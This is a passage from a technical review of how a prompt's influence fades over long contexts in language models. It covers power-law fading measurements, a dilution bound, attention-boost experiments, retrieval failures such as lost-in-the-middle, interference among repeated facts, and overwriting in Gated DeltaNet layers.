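Xiang averaged these differences over windows of 16 tokens and over 8 or 16 passages per pair, and found that their size shrinks roughly as a power law, $t^{-\alpha}$. A larger exponent $\alpha$ means faster fading. At $\alpha = 0.6$, each doubling of the distance removes about a third of the difference. Going from 16 to 1,024 tokens leaves

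$$\left(\frac{1024}{16}\right)^{-0.6} = 64^{-0.6} \approx 0.08,$$

or about 8% of the difference at 16 tokens.

The main measurements used 400 pairs of prompts from public text collections. In a quarter of the pairs, the prompts differed in one word. Each of the other pairs consisted of a sentence and its paraphrase, its French translation or an unrelated sentence. The table gives average exponents for trained models and for models with random weights. The last column shows how much of the last-layer difference at 16 tokens would remain at 1,024 tokens, given those exponents.

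| Model | Weights | $\alpha$, first layer | $\alpha$, last layer | Left in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | Random | 0.73 | 0.36 | 22% |
| Pythia-160m | Trained | 0.97 | 0.66 | 6% |
| Pythia-1b | Random | 0.73 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Pythia-1b | Trained | 0.87 | 0.58 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Random | 0.63 | 0.18 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Trained | 0.74 | 0.58 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Trained | 0.95 | 0.55 | 10% |

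Beyond the first layers, the exponent was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and mostly 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. The size of the change to the prompt had little effect on the exponent. In the last measured layer of trained Pythia-160m, it was 0.69 for one changed word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences, but only 0.59 for paraphrases.

Training makes a model forget faster, which makes sense because the model's task is to predict the passage, and knowing the colour of the fisherman's boat doesn't help. When Xiang put the sentences after the prompt in random order, the exponent for one changed word in the last layer of Pythia-1b fell from 0.60 to 0.48. Xiang suggests that coherent text displaces the prompt by giving the upper layers more relevant recent material to attend to, but did not test this.

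The exponents somewhat overstate the fading. Averaging over passages cancels any difference whose direction depends on the passage, even if it is still large. With a measure that avoids this, the exponents in the upper half of Pythia-160m were 0.52 to 0.57 instead of 0.58 to 0.67. Averaging over 16 tokens could also hide a brief effect at a single token, such as the token just before the model should name the boat's colour.

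### Dilution and relays

If attention spread evenly over all earlier tokens, a 28-token prompt would get 64% of it after 16 further tokens and 2.7% after 1,024. The prompt stays in the context, but its share shrinks roughly as $1/t$, which Xiang calls dilution.

Information from the prompt can also reach later words through the earlier words of the passage, which act as relay tokens. This can't happen in the first layer, because the passage starts from the same embeddings in both runs.

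Xiang's theorem combines the two routes. For a network with $L$ layers and a prompt of $P$ tokens, the size of the difference after the last layer is at most

$$C\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t},$$

where $C$ depends on the network but not on $t$ or $P$. The $1/t$ comes from dilution, and the relays contribute the powers of $\ln t$, which grow much more slowly than $t$. For very long texts, the prompt's influence must therefore disappear.

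The proof requires attention scores to stay below a fixed limit, which they do automatically when a network normalises its vectors before each attention block. It also requires that the vectors entering the normalisation not be too close to zero, because normalising would then magnify tiny differences. Xiang checked this second condition on texts of up to 1,024 tokens but did not prove it for all texts. The theorem doesn't cover sliding-window attention, linear attention or designs that scale up attention scores as the text grows.

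The theorem holds for any text after the prompt, including text that ends with a question about the boat, but it is informative only when $t$ is far larger than $P e^{D}$, where $D$ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores at a given token. In the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, $D$ is typically 17 to 18, and $e^{17}$ is about 24 million. For a 28-token prompt, the bound would therefore be informative only after hundreds of millions of tokens, and Pythia can read only 2,048. The measured exponents are consistent with the theorem but don't confirm it.

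The same arithmetic shows why dilution need not stop a model from retrieving a fact. Suppose an attention head scores "Pepper" 17 points above every other token in a text of a million tokens. The head still gives "Pepper" a weight of

$$\frac{e^{17}}{e^{17}+10^{6}} \approx 0.96.$$

Untrained networks spread their attention much more evenly than trained ones. A simplified model with even attention and one fitted number per layer closely reproduces the curves for untrained Pythia-1b, but Xiang has no comparable model for trained networks.

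Xiang also measured the two routes separately in Pythia-160m. Before training, relays accounted for 73% to 97% of the squared difference late in the text, in every measured layer after the first. In layer 11, the relayed part hardly shrank ($\alpha = 0.01$), while the part read directly from the prompt shrank with an exponent of 0.68. The long memory of untrained networks therefore comes from relays. In the fully trained model, the direct and relayed parts partly cancel, so the total shrinks faster than either part. Xiang considers only the total reliable in that case.

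### When fading starts, and how to slow it

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many stages of training. In layer 11 of Pythia-160m, the exponent rose from 0.41 to 0.68 between training steps 128 and 512 (roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens). Over the same period, attention became less even and the relays began to lose information. Many trained models also give a large share of their attention to the first token, called an "attention sink". In Pythia-160m the sink appeared only after step 1,000, so it can't have started the fading.

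To test whether falling attention causes the fading, Xiang raised the attention scores of prompt tokens by $s\ln\frac{q+1}{P}$, where $q$ is the position attending to them. At full strength ($s=1$), this boost grows fast enough to cancel dilution when attention is spread evenly. As a control, Xiang applied an equally strong boost to the start of the passage. Higher perplexity means the model predicts text less well.

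| Boost strength | $\alpha$, prompt boosted | Rise in perplexity | $\alpha$, passage boosted | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16.1% | 0.53 | 10.3% |

These exponents are for layer 11 of trained Pythia-160m. Boosts tuned to each attention head stopped the fading there altogether but raised perplexity by at least 140%.

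Xiang concludes that the fading depends on dilution. The experiment shows that it depends on declining attention to the prompt, but that decline could have more than one cause. Attention heads may also have learned to prefer recent words, and a boost that grows with distance would counteract that preference too.

### A faded trace is not a lost fact

Xiang's passages contain no questions about the boat. The vectors at the word "red" are still intact, and a question about the boat's colour would produce new queries that might match them. The difference after 1,024 tokens may be small only because nothing in the passage required the colour, so it doesn't show that the model can no longer retrieve it.

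Fading should matter more for standing instructions, which have to influence every word even though no later question refers to them. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. Only 31% of its answers were entirely in French, compared with 94% when Xiang boosted attention to the instruction at half strength. Boosting attention raised a larger model's score from 84% to between 94% and 100%. A constant boost worked as well as one that grew with distance. The extra attention also made the larger model much more likely to start writing about the instruction itself.

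A model's own text can also preserve some properties of a prompt. After two small models had written 512 tokens freely, a classifier could identify the prompt's language with over 80% accuracy from a few words of their output at that point. It could not recover small details of the prompt. The vectors' trace of the language fades like other traces, but the text written so far keeps the model in that language. For example, each new French word makes the next word more likely to be French.

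*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports another failure consistent with evidence losing influence as more text follows it. The study inserted irrelevant essays between the evidence and the question, then tested whether Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B could both reproduce the evidence and solve the problem. In almost every setting, accuracy in solving the problem fell more than accuracy in reproducing the evidence. Several commercial models also did worse when the gap contained only whitespace. A failure to find the evidence can't easily explain these results, and whitespace contains no facts that could compete with the evidence. But a long input might also disrupt a model's reasoning in ways unrelated to the evidence.

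### When the model fails to find the fact

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models of the time used facts near the beginning or end of a long prompt better than facts in the middle. This effect, called "lost in the middle", is the best-known result on long prompts. Fading with distance can't fully explain it, since fading should hurt the earliest facts most. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* suggests that tokens in the middle relay so much information between other tokens that their own content becomes less distinct. The argument relies on an upper limit on how strongly one token can influence another, so it shows only that this could happen.

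According to *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), tests that ask a model to find one distinctive sentence in a long text are largely saturated, but retrieval still relies heavily on matching words and gets much worse when the relevant facts are numerous and scattered.

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed the matching words between the question and the sentence that answers it. In one example, a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To find the right sentence, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most other models' accuracy fell much further.

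*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested two smaller, newer models on this task and on ordinary document questions, which tend to share words with the passages that answer them. It also tested adjusting the models' position encoding based on the question.

| Model | Task | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary questions | 86.4% | 77.0% |
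| Qwen2.5-7B | No matching words | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No matching words, adjusted encoding | 56.5% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary questions | 85.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | No matching words | 30.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | No matching words, adjusted encoding | 38.0% | 8.3% |

At the same length, dilution should affect both tasks, so the much larger losses without matching words suggest that the model failed to find the fact. The adjusted encoding adds no facts to the text, so where it corrected an answer, the fact must already have been available to the model. The low scores at 4,000 tokens also suggest that these small models often can't connect the opera house to Dresden, whatever the length.

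*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends the task to texts of up to a million characters and requires models to cite the sentence that supports their answer, because a wrong answer alone doesn't show which step failed. A model that cites the right sentence and still answers wrongly has found the fact but not used it properly.

*RecaLLM* (2026) found a failure even later in the process, when models copy a value after identifying its key. Models had to solve a maths problem whose answer was a key, then give the value that the prompt listed for that key. They solved the problems well but retrieved values less accurately than when the prompt stated the key. Even when the researchers supplied the right key and the exact words before the value, the models often made up the value. A weak match and interference from the reasoning text are both possible causes.

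### When similar facts compete

Some failures occur because the prompt contains many versions of the same fact. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates such as "visual art: Braque" and later "visual art: Pollock". The stream covered 46 categories with 3 to 400 values each, and the models had to give the latest value in every category.

Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. When there were few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the stream, and some models eventually gave words that had never appeared. Telling the models to ignore old values helped only slightly. These errors are consistent with the models confusing similar facts, plausibly because their labels of list position are blurred.

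Wang and Sun also kept the stream the same length and varied how many categories the models had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when reporting two categories but less than 5% accurate when reporting 46. Wang and Sun conclude that interference limits models independently of length. The result does rule out length as the only cause, but the number of old values per category didn't change either. Since the model could find the latest value among at least 125 when reporting two categories, old values alone don't explain the errors with 46. The difficulty may have come from reporting many answers at once.

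Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used the same kind of stream and asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value in a category. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both. With 300 values, it was 25% for the first and 3% for the latest. Every model did better overall on first values.

This is the opposite of what fading with distance predicts, because the latest value is closer to the question. Causal masking may explain the difference, though neither study tested this. When a model reads the first value in a category, it can mark that value as the first, and the mark stays correct. Every value is also the latest when the model reads it, but the model can't go back and mark it as outdated after reading a newer one, so it has to work out which value is the latest when it reaches the question.

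Chattaraj and Raj summarised each model's accuracy over all stream lengths in a score with a maximum of about 188.

| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 178.3 | 67.9 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |

Claude 4.5 Opus, from late 2025, did almost as well on the latest values as on the first, so large language models can overcome this problem. A model that recognises an entry as outdated can practically ignore it by giving it an attention weight very close to zero, although *Learning to Forget* (2026) argues that standard attention has no way to suppress outdated entries selectively.

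Some of Chattaraj and Raj's numbers need caution. They report that GPT-5 got only 38% of first values right in the longest streams, but with linear interpolation that result would limit its score to about 182. Their conclusion that model size helps with first values but not with latest ones depends on guesses about the sizes of commercial models, including 2.5 trillion parameters for both GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano.

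When asked for the latest value, models most often erred by giving another value from the same category (56% of errors), which is clear evidence of confusion. When asked for the first, they gave no value in 51% of errors. A faded trace or a failed search could explain those omissions, and the answers alone don't show which. Made-up values accounted for less than 1% of errors for both questions, far rarer than Wang and Sun's results would suggest.

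### Layers that can overwrite the past

Models such as Qwen3.5, which mix Gated DeltaNet layers with ordinary attention, need separate treatment. Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention, and its running state is a matrix $M$ of fixed size. Each new token updates the matrix as follows:

$$M_t = g_t\,M_{t-1}\,(I - b_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + b_t\,v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

Here $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the token's key and value, with the key scaled to length 1, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The number $b_t$ controls how strongly the token writes to the matrix, and $g_t$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old matrix is kept. To read from the matrix, the layer multiplies it by a query.

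Suppose the matrix stores a value $v_1$ for "Pepper" under the key $k_1$, and a later token writes $v_2$ under the key $k_2$ with $g=b=1$. If $c$ is the dot product of the two keys, a query equal to $k_1$ now returns

$$(1-c^2)\,v_1 + c\,v_2.$$

If the keys are unrelated ($c=0$), the value for "Pepper" is intact. At $c=0.6$, the layer returns $0.64\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$. If the keys are identical, the new value replaces the old one. The factor $g$ can also erase facts without any competing key. If $g$ is 0.999 at every token, 36% of a stored value remains after 1,024 tokens, and if it is 0.99, almost nothing remains. The model computes $g$ for each token, so training could make it keep $g$ close to 1 when a fact is worth keeping.

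In these layers, later text can destroy information that a better query could otherwise have retrieved, although the ordinary attention layers may still have access to it. Replacing an old value might even help in Wang and Sun's task, where only the latest value counts.

There is little evidence on such mixed designs. Xiang measured only models with ordinary attention throughout, and Jumle's swaps in Qwen3.5-2B used a prompt too short for much overwriting. Modarressi and colleagues included one mixed model, Jamba 1.5 Mini, whose accuracy also fell with length, but their test can't show which layers were responsible. A more direct experiment would block the ordinary attention layers from reading the fact or any copies of it at later positions, add increasing amounts of text, and then ask about the fact. Any correct answers would then have to come from what the linear-attention layers had kept.
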